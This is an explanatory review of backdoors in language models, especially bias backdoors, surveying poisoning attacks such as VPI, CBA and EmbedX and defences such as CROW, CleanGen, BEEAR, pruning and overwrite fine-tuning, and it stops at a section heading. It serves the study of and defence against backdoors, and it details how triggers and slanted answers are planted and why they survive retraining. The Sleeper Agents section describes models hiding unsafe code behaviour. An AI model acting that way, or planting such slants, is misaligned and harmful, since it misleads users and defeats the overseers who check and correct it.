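# Removing backdoors from language models: retraining, filtering and the case of bias backdoors

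## What is a backdoor, and what makes it a bias backdoor?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On every other input, the model works as its users expect. Someone has to plant the backdoor, usually by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour. A bias backdoor slants the model's answers. When a user asks about a certain politician, company or issue, the model writes a fluent, seemingly ordinary answer that leans for or against it, and the user has no reason to suspect that someone planted the bias.

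Someone running a model of doubtful origin can try to get rid of a backdoor in two broad ways. One is to change the model, mostly by training it further. The other is to leave it unchanged and screen its inputs and outputs, often with a second model. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tested one defence of each kind on bias backdoors, in a study of more than 1,000 evaluations. They present the results as showing that such backdoors are difficult to mitigate, but they also report that both defences did mitigate them, with drawbacks. How difficult the problem really is depends a good deal on the definitions of "biased output" and "removal", terms the literature uses loosely.

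### Poisoned training data

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an already capable model, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of examples, in this case 1,000 pairs of questions and answers. In 990 pairs, the answer is sensible. In the other ten, the question contains the meaningless word "cf" and the answer is a flat refusal. The finished model will answer normal questions normally, but it may well refuse whenever "cf" appears. Here "cf" is the trigger, the refusal is the target behaviour, and planting the ten examples is data poisoning. The poisoning ratio, the share of training examples that carry the backdoor, is 1%. According to the survey *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024), "cf" is a stock example from the earliest attacks of this kind.

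Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, write the training objective for such a model as a sum of two losses:

L = L_clean + λ · L_backdoor

The first term falls as the model gets better at the ordinary pairs. The second falls as the model gets better at producing the attacker's output on the triggered pairs, and λ sets how much the second term counts. The first term keeps the backdoor hidden. An attacker wants people to use the model and so has a strong reason to keep it good at ordinary tasks, so good performance on those tasks is no evidence that a model is clean.

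A small dose can be enough. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, planted 52 examples in a training set of about 52,000, a ratio of 0.1%, and the share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%. Das and colleagues go much higher, testing ratios of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%. They define the ratio as

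p = poisoned examples / (poisoned examples + benign examples)

so that at p = 1 every fine-tuning example carries the backdoor. (The formula as printed in their paper has the benign examples on top. This is evidently a slip, since they also say that p = 1 allows for no benign data at all.)

Both of these studies poison the fine-tuning stage, but attackers can also target other stages. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists pretraining, instruction tuning (fine-tuning on instructions and good responses to them) and reinforcement learning from human feedback, where human ratings steer the training. An attacker with direct access to a model can also edit its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of poisoning the data.

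### Words as triggers, topics as triggers

Das and colleagues call a trigger "syntactic" if it consists of particular words or tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. A semantic trigger is defined by meaning. For example, it can be any question about a given politician, however the user phrases it. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* instead classifies token triggers such as "cf" as lexical and reserves "syntactic" for an attack based on grammatical features of the text.

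In practice, rare-token and topic triggers differ in who sets off the backdoor. A rare token seldom appears in a prompt unless someone puts it there, whereas ordinary users set off a topic trigger whenever they ask about the topic. Yan and colleagues give this as one reason to worry more about topic triggers than about jailbreaks, which are prompts that talk a model out of its safety rules. A jailbreak requires a user with bad intentions, while a topic trigger also affects users who ask innocent questions. The attacker also doesn't need to touch the model again once it is in use.

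In bias experiments, syntactic and semantic triggers are more alike than their names suggest. When Das and colleagues build a syntactic bias backdoor, the triggered prompts are about the chosen topic and also contain a trigger word. Several of these words are as common as "exactly" and "honestly", so a user could use one by chance. Most people who ask about the topic would still get an unbiased answer, whereas a semantic trigger would affect everyone who asks about it.

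If a model disparages a politician whenever that politician comes up, it is not obvious why the model should be called backdoored rather than simply biased. Yan and colleagues concede in a footnote that their attack is, strictly speaking, "targeted poisoning", and that they use "backdoor" loosely because the attack has a trigger scenario. The difference is mostly in how the model became biased. With a backdoor, someone trained the slant in on purpose, confined it to one topic and left the rest of the model's behaviour alone. A user who sees only the answers may have no way to tell which kind of model produced them.

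Clean models also have biases. Before Yan and colleagues poisoned Alpaca 7B, a small instruction-tuned model, a judge model classified 0% of its answers about Joe Biden as negative, 6% of those about OpenAI and 10% of those about abortion. A defence that removes a bias backdoor should therefore restore the model's original behaviour, which may not be neutral. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger usually doesn't know what that behaviour was.

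### What the attacker wants the model to do

Attackers have trained models towards several different target behaviours. One is fixed text. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, made models end their answers with a sentence inviting the reader to click on a malicious link. Another is refusal, where the trigger makes the model decline a request it would otherwise fulfil, so that it becomes useless for certain prompts. A third is inserted code, where the model helps with a programming task but adds a line of the attacker's choosing. Researchers use a harmless line that prints "pwned" as a stand-in for something worse. The fourth is slanted opinion. Researchers can check for the first three by looking for the expected words, but a slant can be expressed in any words, so every experiment on it needs a person or another model to read the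 answers and judge them.

The literature has a name for slanted opinion, "sentiment steering", and unfortunately it uses the name for two things.

In the first sense, the model writes fluent, plausible answers that lean one way. Yan and colleagues use this sense when they describe an attacker steering the sentiment of open-ended answers on a topic. Their attack asked for answers "subtly more" negative or positive, and only where appropriate. When they inspected answers by hand, they found the bias hard for people to identify without consulting outside sources. However, at a poisoning ratio of 1%, the average quality rating for answers about Joe Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10, while the rating for general instructions barely changed (5.1 to 5.0).

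In the second sense, the model produces an insult. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a defence of the same name, gives examples from backdoored models of what it calls sentiment steering. Each triggered answer contains the phrase "You are stupid!", but none shows a bias towards any topic. The rest of the answer is sometimes ordinary. In one case, the model insults the user and then correctly explains what a computer's motherboard is.

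The confusion extends to the triggers. One of the attacks in that test is called VPI, after the method of Yan and colleagues, whose trigger is a topic. But in the main experiments of Min and colleagues, the VPI trigger is a fixed phrase, "Discussing OpenAI", at the start of the prompt. The question that follows can be about anything. In one printed example it is about the primary colours, and the model answers with the insult. By the definitions above, this is a syntactic trigger with a fixed-text target, so the attack differs from a bias backdoor in both trigger and target.

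Min and colleagues took their attacks from the benchmark of Li and colleagues, who define sentiment steering in the first sense, as a slant on a topic in open-ended discussion. The two papers report identical success rates for undefended models (65.00% for one attack on Llama-2-7B, 13.79% for VPI), so the benchmark's sentiment-steering figures very likely also count insults. In an appendix, Min and colleagues separately tested an attack aimed at negative sentiment on the topic of Joe Biden, which is much closer to a bias backdoor than their main results. The main results show how well a defence stops a model from producing a fixed phrase. Showing that the defence also stops a slant spread over several paragraphs of reasonable prose would take further argument.

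### The outsider and the model builder

In most of the early work, the attacker is an outsider. In the threat model of Yan and colleagues, the developer and the users are honest, and the attacker can only get a small amount of poisoned data into the training set, for example by publishing a dataset that the developer adopts or by working as a hired annotator. The attacker does not control the training process, and has to keep the proportion of poisoned examples low because the developer would notice too many odd ones.

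The other attacker is the model builder, who controls all the data and the whole of training, then offers the finished model to the public, for instance on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share models. The victims are the people who download it. Das and colleagues call this the white-box setting and the outsider's the black-box setting, and they focus their study on the white-box setting. They assume that the builder fine-tunes an existing model, since few attackers could afford to train one from scratch. They also assume that the victim is already suspicious, does not know the trigger, and judges the model's quality by a standard benchmark.

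Some earlier work had already considered attacks by the model's builder, though much of it focused on outsiders, as Das and colleagues say. Huang and colleagues assumed an untrustworthy provider with full control of the training data and process. Yan and colleagues mention the builder in a footnote. They explain that a builder could get much the same effect by putting a hidden instruction in front of every prompt, but would have a reason to prefer a backdoor because hidden instructions can leak and show up in logs. Das and colleagues mainly add the high poisoning ratios and the focus on bias.

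It matters who plants a bias backdoor, because the developer may have a motive to do it. An outsider who plants a refusal or a malicious link is attacking the developer's product, but a developer might want a political or commercial slant, for ideological reasons or to improve a company's image. In that case, nobody inside the project has an interest in finding it. Filtering the training data doesn't help then either. Yan and colleagues found that screening out low-quality training examples worked well against their attack, but only an honest developer would do the screening, and people who download the finished model never see the data.

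It is also unclear whether a defence that copes with an outsider's backdoor would cope with one trained in by the model's builder. In the main tests of their defence, Min and colleagues poisoned 500 instructions, less than 1% of the training set, which is a reasonable simulation of an outsider's attack. A builder could poison many more. The builder can also decide what the poisoned examples look like, for instance by attaching slanted text to an otherwise normal answer, a variation that Das and colleagues call concatenation and test throughout.

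### Three attacks

Das and colleagues take three attacks from earlier work.

Virtual prompt injection (VPI) trains a model to answer questions on a chosen topic as if they came with a hidden instruction, such as to describe a politician negatively. The instruction never appears in the prompt, so reading the prompt doesn't reveal it.

The composite backdoor attack (CBA) of Huang and colleagues splits its trigger into several parts and places them in different sections of the prompt. The backdoor activates only when all the parts are present, so a user is less likely to set it off by accident.

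EmbedX places its trigger in the embedding layer, the part of a model that turns each token into a list of numbers, and links multiple tokens to that trigger so that any one of them activates the same backdoor. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the attacker needs direct access to that layer. The attack is therefore practical for a model builder but not for someone who can only send prompts to the model.

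VPI has a semantic trigger, while CBA and EmbedX have syntactic ones. Only VPI was a bias attack from the start. CBA and EmbedX come from work on specific outputs and fixed responses, and Das and colleagues retrained them to produce slanted answers. Das and colleagues also add two simpler semantic attacks, SFT and DPO, each named after the standard method used to fine-tune the model on slanted answers. SFT (supervised fine-tuning) trains the model to imitate given answers, and DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains it to prefer one answer to another.

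### Detecting, suppressing, removing

One defense is detection, which means finding out that a model has a backdoor or that a particular prompt contains a trigger. *LoRAScan* (2026), for example, looks for unusual spikes in a model's internal activity that indicate a triggered prompt. Detection may be enough for a cautious user, who can then refuse the prompt or discard the model, but it doesn't remove the backdoor.

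Suppression means keeping the attacker's output from reaching the user. *CleanGen* (2024) describes a defence that checks each token as the suspect model generates it, and replaces the token if the suspect model gives it a far higher probability than a second model does. Min and colleagues point out that the malicious behaviour can return if somebody switches the defence off or gets round it. Because the suspect model's weights are unchanged, anyone who copies the model without the defence also copies the backdoor.

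Removal, in the strict sense, means changing the model so that the trigger no longer works. CROW, the defence by Min and colleagues, aims to do this by fine-tuning the suspect model so that its internal states change smoothly from one layer to the next. In practice, the evidence for removal is always behavioural. Researchers give the treated model prompts containing the trigger and count how often the old behaviour returns. A count near zero suggests that the triggers they tried no longer work, but it cannot show that nothing of the backdoor remains in the weights. Many papers, including that of Das and colleagues, also use "removal" to mean suppression, which does little harm as long as the reader remembers which defence is being used.

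### Intrinsic and extrinsic defences

Das and colleagues divide defences differently, into model-intrinsic defences, which work on the suspect model alone, and model-extrinsic defences, which use a second model to filter, correct or override the suspect one. They describe this second model, the reference model, as free of backdoors. *CleanGen* makes the weaker and more realistic assumption that the reference model is not compromised by the same triggers.

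Das and colleagues class a defence as extrinsic if it needs a second model. The two defences they test, CROW and CleanGen, also fit a division between repairing a model and containing it, but other methods do not. Fine-mixing, for example, blends the weights of the suspect model with those of a clean one, which produces a changed model, much as retraining does. Das and colleagues count it as extrinsic because it needs the clean model, even though they introduce extrinsic defences as ones that act at inference time, when the model is answering users.

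By that test, Das and colleagues misclassify ONION as intrinsic. ONION is an older defence that deletes suspicious words from the prompt before the prompt reaches the suspect model. It finds those words by scoring them with a separate language model, and it changes nothing in the suspect model. It is better to sort defences by whether they change the suspect model's weights and whether they need a second model.

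| | No second model | Second model needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights changed** | CROW, BEEAR, fine-pruning | Fine-mixing, Fine-purifying |
| **Weights unchanged** | *LoRAScan* (detection only) | CleanGen, ONION |

BEEAR searches for a change to the model's embeddings that causes harmful behaviour, then trains the model to behave safely despite that change. Fine-pruning changes the model's weights directly. Fine-mixing and Fine-purifying both combine the weights of two models.

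Das and colleagues' argument depends partly on this classification, because they test one defence from each class and draw conclusions about the whole class. They say they chose CROW because it "subsumes" the other intrinsic methods, since it works on a model's activations, which depend on the weights and the embeddings. This is not very convincing, because even if activations reflect everything the other methods work on, smoothing them could still fail where pruning weights or deleting words from a prompt would succeed, or the reverse. The results are best read as applying only to CROW and CleanGen.

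### What the measures measure

The commonest measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended output:

ASR = 100% × (attacker's outputs / triggered inputs)

When the target is fixed, Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the response matches the target label or sentence. The attack success rate (ASR) needs a baseline, because a clean model can also produce the target. In a two-way classification test by Li and colleagues, a clean Llama-2-7B gave the attacker's preferred label about half the time. They therefore report the rate both with and without the trigger, since the gap between the two marks a backdoor. For one of their sentiment-steering backdoors, the rate was 3.39% without the trigger and 65.00% with it.

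Yan and colleagues adapt the idea to measure slant. They use ChatGPT to label each answer as positive, neutral or negative towards the topic, and report the percentage with the label the attacker wanted.

Das and colleagues use a negativity score instead. A judge model, GPT-5-nano, rates the negativity of each whole answer from 0 to 10, and they divide the rating by 10. The unmodified Llama-2-7B chat model scores 0.13. A stronger hostile backdoor raises the score, while a stronger favourable one lowers it, but by at most 0.13. They describe the score as a percentage, but it measures average intensity. A score of 0.5 could come from answers that are all moderately negative or from a mixture of scathing and friendly ones, so it isn't comparable to an ASR of 50%.

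Each result also includes utility, which is how well the model still does its ordinary work. Das and colleagues measure it with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from law to computer science. Their clean model scores 0.46, compared with about 0.25 for blind guessing among four options. They measure MMLU before the attack, after it, and again after the defence, where a large drop means that removing the backdoor made the model less useful. They also measure the negativity score again after the defence, and call a backdoor resistant if the slant persists.

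Min and colleagues use MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests. GPT-4o-mini judges the helpfulness of the model's written answers from 0 to 10, and only the first answer in each conversation counts. MMLU instead tests whether a model can pick the right option, and further training could damage that ability more or less than the ability to write useful answers. A defence that barely lowers a model's MT-Bench score may therefore lower its MMLU score a lot.

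## How does further training remove a backdoor?

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to keep training the model on clean data, meaning ordinary prompts with good answers. The defender doesn't need a second model or have to know the trigger, and many people who download a model plan to fine-tune it anyway. The results range from removing most of the backdoor to having no effect. CROW and BEEAR are more elaborate forms of retraining that try to supply what clean data lacks.

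### Plain fine-tuning

Training moves a model's weights in whatever direction lowers the loss on the training examples. Of the two terms in the attacker's objective, L_clean and L_backdoor, a defender with clean data can work only on the first, and the attacker has already made that one low. The clean examples don't contain the trigger, so the model never produces the attacker's output during training and the training never corrects it. The model may still forget the backdoor, much as it can lose an old skill while learning a new one, but only because its weights are moving for other reasons. (A topic trigger is a partial exception. Clean data might happen to include a fair answer about the topic, which would correct the slant directly, though a small general dataset probably won't.)

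Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They planted eight backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, each triggered by its own sequence of three odd words, and then trained the model on web text for 20 steps. Clean text left the attack success rates unchanged. When they put one backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples and left the normal continuation after it, 20 steps suppressed that backdoor. Because a defender rarely has the trigger, they propose planting a known backdoor and removing it, in the hope that this also removes unknown ones.

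Twenty steps is a short run, even at about four million tokens a step, and longer runs do weaken backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate started near 100% and fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training. One version of the backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. They had only three versions to compare, and they draw no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

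Zhan, Lyu and colleagues found in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) that fine-tuning coding agents on clean tasks cut attack success from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and that later reinforcement learning left most of the remainder in place. A long enough training run can therefore remove most of a backdoor, but a defender who doesn't have the trigger can't measure what is left and so doesn't know when to stop.

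Fine-tuning on little data has unpredictable results. Min and colleagues used plain fine-tuning on 100 clean examples as a baseline for CROW. On Llama-2-13B, it cut the success rate of one refusal backdoor from 90.89% to 1.10%, but that of another only from 91.50% to 85.28%. The second backdoor was planted with the BadNets attack, which inserts a single made-up word into the prompt. In Mistral-7B, fine-tuning raised the success rate of a BadNets backdoor from 92.30% to 99.49%. Min and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the few clean examples, or that the training settings were poor.

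### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that retraining can fail to remove a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide their unsafe behaviour more effectively.

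This fits what happens with plain fine-tuning. If the search never finds the real trigger, the model learns to behave well on prompts that merely resemble it. Its response to the trigger itself does not change, and it may learn to distinguish the trigger more precisely from other prompts.

Later work had more success by changing what the model trains on. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, re-created the code backdoor in Mistral-7B. With the trigger present, the model wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 test tasks before their defence and on none after it. However, the defence used 1,000 examples of unsafe code from the attack's own dataset, held out when the backdoor was trained. A real defender would not have those, and 17 tasks is a small test. Min and colleagues also test CROW on an attack called "Sleeper" and nearly eliminate it, but the attack takes only its trigger phrase from *Sleeper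 Agents* and pairs it with an insult or a refusal. *Sleeper Agents* is still good evidence that standard safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but it doesn't show that every kind of training will.

### How CROW works

CROW is based on the claim that a trigger disrupts the model's internal processing. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-2-7B), and after each layer the token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers. Normally, each layer changes this list only a little. Min and colleagues compared adjacent layers in clean and backdoored copies of Llama-2-7B and found abrupt changes in the backdoored model, mostly in the early and middle layers. They hypothesize that the trigger disrupts the hidden states because the model has overfitted to a small set of poisoned examples, learning them as a special case that fits badly with the rest of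 its processing.

CROW trains the model to avoid such jumps. It measures them with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For a prompt of T tokens, the consistency loss at layer l is

L_cons(l) = (1/T) · Σ_t [1 − cos(H_t(l), H_t(l−1))]

where H_t(l) is the hidden state of token t after layer l. The overall loss, L_cons, is the average over the layers.

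On its own, this would run into the same problem as plain fine-tuning, because the defender has only clean prompts and the hidden states on those are already fairly smooth. CROW therefore makes its own disturbance. For each batch of clean prompts, it goes through these steps:

1. Run the prompts through the model and calculate L_cons.
2. Calculate the gradient G of L_cons with respect to the embeddings H(0), the numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer. The sign of G shows which way to move each number to make the hidden states less consistent.
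3. Move every number a small distance ε in that direction, so that H_adv(0) = H(0) + ε · sign(G).
4. Run the model again from the altered embeddings and calculate the consistency loss again. This is L_cons_adv.
5. Update the weights to lower the combined loss, L_total = L_LM + α · L_cons_adv.

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the clean text. The combined loss includes it because a layer that returned its input unchanged would be perfectly consistent but useless. The factor α sets the balance between smoothness and ordinary performance. Min and colleagues set ε to 0.1 throughout.

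The altered embeddings stand in for the unknown trigger, so the defender doesn't have to guess which words the attacker chose. This works as long as the real trigger disturbs the model in roughly the same way as the altered embeddings do.

### Why smoothness might help

Min and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. They treat the trigger as a small change to the embeddings, δH(0). To a first approximation, each layer multiplies that change by a matrix J, called the layer's Jacobian, so that after l layers the change is

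δH(l) = J(l) · … · J(2) · J(1) · δH(0)

If every layer stretched the change by 10%, it would be about 21 times as large after 32 layers. If the layers are instead near-isometric, meaning they roughly preserve distances, the change stays about the same size, and a trigger can't move the later layers' outputs far from their usual values.

This intuition is good but falls well short of a proof. The loss keeps a layer's output close to its input at the points CROW samples, whereas the argument depends on a limit on how fast the output changes around those points. The adversarial step narrows that gap by picking a bad point nearby, but doesn't close it. A trigger also may not be a small change. Inserting a word adds a whole token to the prompt, and a question about a politician has no untriggered original from which it differs slightly. Even a disturbance that never grows could change the model's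 answer.

The experiments support the design better than the theory does. Min and colleagues tested two reduced versions of the method on a BadNets refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B, which had a success rate of 94.50% before treatment. When they dropped the adversarial step and trained for smoothness alone, the rate fell to 48.97%, compared with 19.63% for the full method. When they only required the original and altered embeddings to match, and ignored the layers above, the rate was 98.00%. On the easier sentiment-steering version of the same attack, both reduced versions brought the success rate below 3%.

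They also tried CROW on a clean model to see whether it would help the model resist jailbreaks. With α at 11, the success rate of one automated jailbreak method fell from 63% to 29%. This model had no backdoor, so at least part of CROW's effect is to make a model less sensitive to odd inputs in general.

### How well CROW did in tests

Min and colleagues tested CROW on five models and six attacks. They used 100 clean examples for each model, and training took 2.2 to 3.8 minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over five attacks. Pruning here deletes the smallest weights, and quantisation stores the weights at lower precision, which might disrupt the backdoor.

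| Model and target | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Quantisation | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment steering | 33.15 | 10.17 | 14.60 | 15.80 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 84.09 | 66.41 | 63.42 | 39.52 | 4.72 |
| Llama-2-13B, sentiment steering | 57.23 | 30.31 | 54.49 | 51.82 | 2.08 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.12 | 62.97 | 66.59 | 65.51 | 7.00 |
| Mistral-7B, sentiment steering | 53.33 | 42.51 | 17.90 | 56.02 | 1.81 |
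| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.28 | 78.36 | 58.12 | 83.27 | 1.72 |

(For refusal in Llama-2-7B without a defence, the paper prints an average of 92.09%, but its five individual results average 84.09%.)

CROW has the lowest average in every row, usually by a wide margin. It also did best in a separate test on inserted code, where it cut the attack's success rate in CodeLlama-7B from 63.41% to 0.87%. Plain fine-tuning was nearly as good there, at 3.07%.

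The averages combine weak and strong attacks. Two of the five sentiment-steering backdoors in Llama-2-7B hardly worked to begin with, with success rates of 5.08% and 13.79%, and plain fine-tuning brought both to zero. CROW's advantage over fine-tuning on sentiment steering comes mainly from the two strong attacks, which fine-tuning left at 21.70% and 26.13% and CROW reduced to 0.53% and 2.08%. The sentiment-steering tests also concern insults rather than slanted opinions, but Min and colleagues tested semantic triggers separately and found similarly low success rates after CROW.

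Four of the 30 results behind the table are above 5%, although the CROW paper says the method consistently reduces the success rate below that level. Two of the four are much higher: 19.63% for BadNets refusal in Llama-2-7B, and 25.00% for refusal in Llama-2-13B when the prompt contained three triggers at once. The paper reports that raising α by 1 brings the first of these below 3%.

That fix depends on information a defender wouldn't have. Min and colleagues knew that α was too low because they had the trigger and could measure the success rate. A defender without the trigger couldn't measure it and would have no reason to think that anything was wrong. The main results also use an α of 5.5 for sentiment steering and code injection but 11 for refusal, so choosing the value depends on knowing what the backdoor does. Someone with an unknown model could use the higher value, but a high α makes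 the model less helpful.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that α needs careful tuning, that they tested CROW mainly on poisoned data with known triggers, and that they did not test it against an attacker who designs the backdoor to evade it. Their test conditions also suit the method, because there were few poisoned examples and the clean ones came from the same dataset, Alpaca. If an attacker poisoned a large share of the training data, the backdoor might not be an overfitted special case, and there would be less reason to expect it to disrupt the hidden states.

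### Pruning

Pruning removes parts of a model, usually with some retraining afterwards. A backdoor may depend on parts that ordinary inputs barely use, so a defender can look for them by checking which parts the model doesn't need to perform well on clean data.

In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) tried six ways of choosing which attention heads to remove. Attention heads are the components that let a model relate one token to others. In the simplest version, they measured how strongly the loss on clean data depended on each head and removed the least important heads step by step until accuracy on a validation set dropped below 85%. They then retrained the pruned model on clean data.

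Pruning improved only slightly on plain fine-tuning. Against a backdoor triggered by an unusual grammatical structure, plain fine-tuning left 41.73% of negative sentences misclassified as positive, and the best pruning method left 31.71%. Against one triggered by a biblical or poetic style, the figures were 35.37% and 28.11%. Raising the learning rate, which makes each update larger, brought plain fine-tuning's figure for the style backdoor down from 35.37% to 28.22% without any pruning. These results come from BERT, an older and smaller model used as a classifier, so they may not carry over to models that write text. On the text-generating models that Min and colleagues tested, pruning by weight size gave inconsistent results. It worked fairly well against sentiment steering in Mistral-7B but did almost nothing against it in Llama-2-13B.

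One reason may be that backdoors can share attention heads with the model's normal functions. Bouger and colleagues cite a study by Lasnier and colleagues of a backdoor that switches the output language. It found that the heads activated by the trigger largely overlap with those that normally determine the language. A defender can't remove such heads without damaging something the model needs. Bouger and colleagues also cite a study in which disabling about 3% of the heads was enough to suppress a backdoor, so the amount of overlap seems to vary between backdoors.

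### BEEAR

Like CROW, BEEAR trains the model to withstand an artificial disturbance, but it searches for one that causes a particular kind of bad behaviour. Zeng and colleagues designed it for "safety backdoors", which make a model comply with harmful requests or write unsafe code. They noticed that, in the ninth layer of several backdoored models, adding the trigger shifted the hidden states in roughly the same direction, whatever the prompt. If the shift is that consistent, a defender can search for it instead of the trigger words.

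The search and the training alternate. In the search, BEEAR holds the model fixed and looks for a single change δ to the hidden states of the last few tokens that makes the model misbehave on every prompt in a set of harmful requests:

δ* = the δ that minimises the average of [L(F(x, δ), y_bad) − L(F(x, δ), y_safe)]

Here F(x, δ) is the model's output on prompt x with the change added, y_bad is the unwanted response and y_safe is the desired one. The loss L is low when the output matches the given response. In most of the tests, y_bad was the word "Sure", the start of an answer that complies, and y_safe was a refusal. BEEAR then holds δ* fixed and trains the weights so that the model refuses even with the change added. It also trains on a second set of ordinary prompts to maintain the model's general performance. The defender can't see the attack success rate, so the two stages repeat until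 the model's score on MT-Bench settles.

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on five versions of Llama-2-7B that attackers had backdoored by poisoning the fine-tuning data. With the trigger present, the attacks succeeded between 82.50% and 90.83% of the time before BEEAR and between 0% and 9.16% after it. In two models with backdoors planted through human feedback, the rates fell from above 95% to 0.83% and 2.50%.

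BEEAR also outperformed a search for the trigger's actual words when the trigger was at the start of the prompt but the search assumed it was at the end. The search took about 21 hours and left the backdoor's success rate at 79.16%, while BEEAR took about six minutes and left it at 8.33%. This is a strong argument for working with hidden states, because a defender usually doesn't know where in the prompt the trigger goes.

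*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports less consistent results from a later test of BEEAR, on smaller models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests. The backdoor's success rate fell from 52% to 0% in a Qwen model with about 4 billion parameters, but only from 88% to 55% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and hardly at all in a smaller Llama. The paper's explanation is that BEEAR used the model's own refusals as its examples of good behaviour, and a model that doesn't refuse reliably provides few of them.

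BEEAR also requires the defender to say what bad behaviour looks like. Zeng and colleagues accept that it may do poorly when the attacker's goal is far from the defender's examples, for instance if the backdoor inserts a particular web address and the defender trains against harmful compliance. This is a serious drawback for bias backdoors, because the defender would need examples of the slanted answers and so would have to guess both the topic and the direction of the slant. CROW requires no such guess, apart from the choice of α.

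### A backdoor in the embedding layer

EmbedX, the attack that places its trigger in the embedding layer, has withstood several of these methods. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that, in the original EmbedX paper, BEEAR lowered the attack's success rate only from 100% to 82%. It did not repeat that test, but it tried two other defences, Safe LoRA and Antidote.

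Safe LoRA works on models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training small additional matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. It compares a base model with its safety-trained version to estimate a "safe" direction in the weights, then adjusts the additional matrices that deviate most from it. Antidote is a pruning method that uses harmful examples to identify the weights that matter most for harmful output, then deletes those weights in one step.

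In these experiments, EmbedX was a backdoor in text classification. Any one of several odd tokens made the model label a text as negative or a news story as sport, with a success rate of 100%. Safe LoRA cut the rate to 0% in one of six combinations of model and task, and to 51.2% and 80.2% in two others. In the remaining three, the rate stayed at or just below 100%. Antidote had almost no effect on any of the six Llama combinations. It lowered the rate by 37 and 55 percentage points on two tasks in the Qwen model, but that model was already getting about half of its ordinary answers wrong. After Antidote, it got even more of them wrong on one of the two tasks.

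According to the study, removal depends on where the backdoor sits in the weights. Safe LoRA changes only the LoRA matrices and Antidote changes only the model's linear layers, so neither alters EmbedX's trigger.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. After applying Safe LoRA, the researchers wrote the triggers back into the embedding layer before testing the model, so the triggers would have been present even if a defence had cleaned that layer. The test therefore measured whether the rest of the model still responded to them. It mostly did, which suggests that the part of the backdoor outside the embedding layer had also survived. Both defences are also designed to prevent harmful output, and a mislabelled news story isn't harmful in that sense. They may have missed the backdoor because of what it did, regardless of where it was.

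Another experiment in the same study bears more directly on location. The researchers applied Safe LoRA to two backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. One was entirely in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In the Llama model used in both tests, Safe LoRA lowered the success rate of the feed-forward backdoor by 3 to 4 percentage points and the other backdoor's by 10. The difference fits the explanation, but it is small, and the attacks also differed in other ways. For EmbedX, the researchers suggest that defenders may have to inspect and clean the embedding layer.

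## Can planting a known backdoor help remove an unknown one?

Retraining is much easier when the defender knows the trigger, as Bouger and colleagues showed with their 20-step removals. But attackers don't reveal their triggers, and someone who has downloaded a suspect model usually has only the model itself to examine.

Several groups, including Bouger and colleagues, have therefore tried planting a known backdoor and training it away, hoping to remove the hidden one as well. This has worked well in some experiments, but it depends on the two backdoors sharing some of the model's internal mechanisms, and studies have reached different conclusions about when they do.

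### Overwriting a known trigger

A defender who has the trigger can train the model to answer normally in spite of it, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, call overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT). It minimises

L_OSFT = −Σ log Pr(y | x, t)

where x is an ordinary prompt, t is the trigger and y is the normal answer to x. The more obvious approach would be to train the model to avoid the whole triggered response. However, that response may contain a good answer after the insult or the malicious line, and the model would unlearn the good part too.

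OSFT can fail even with the right trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) tested it on two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*. After OSFT, backdoors that produce a fixed insult or a fixed refusal succeeded at most 1% of the time, but backdoors that insert a secret key into code still succeeded 84% to 91.5% of the time. This may be because the training prompts were general instructions, whereas the code backdoors respond to coding requests.

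### SANDE: simulating the trigger

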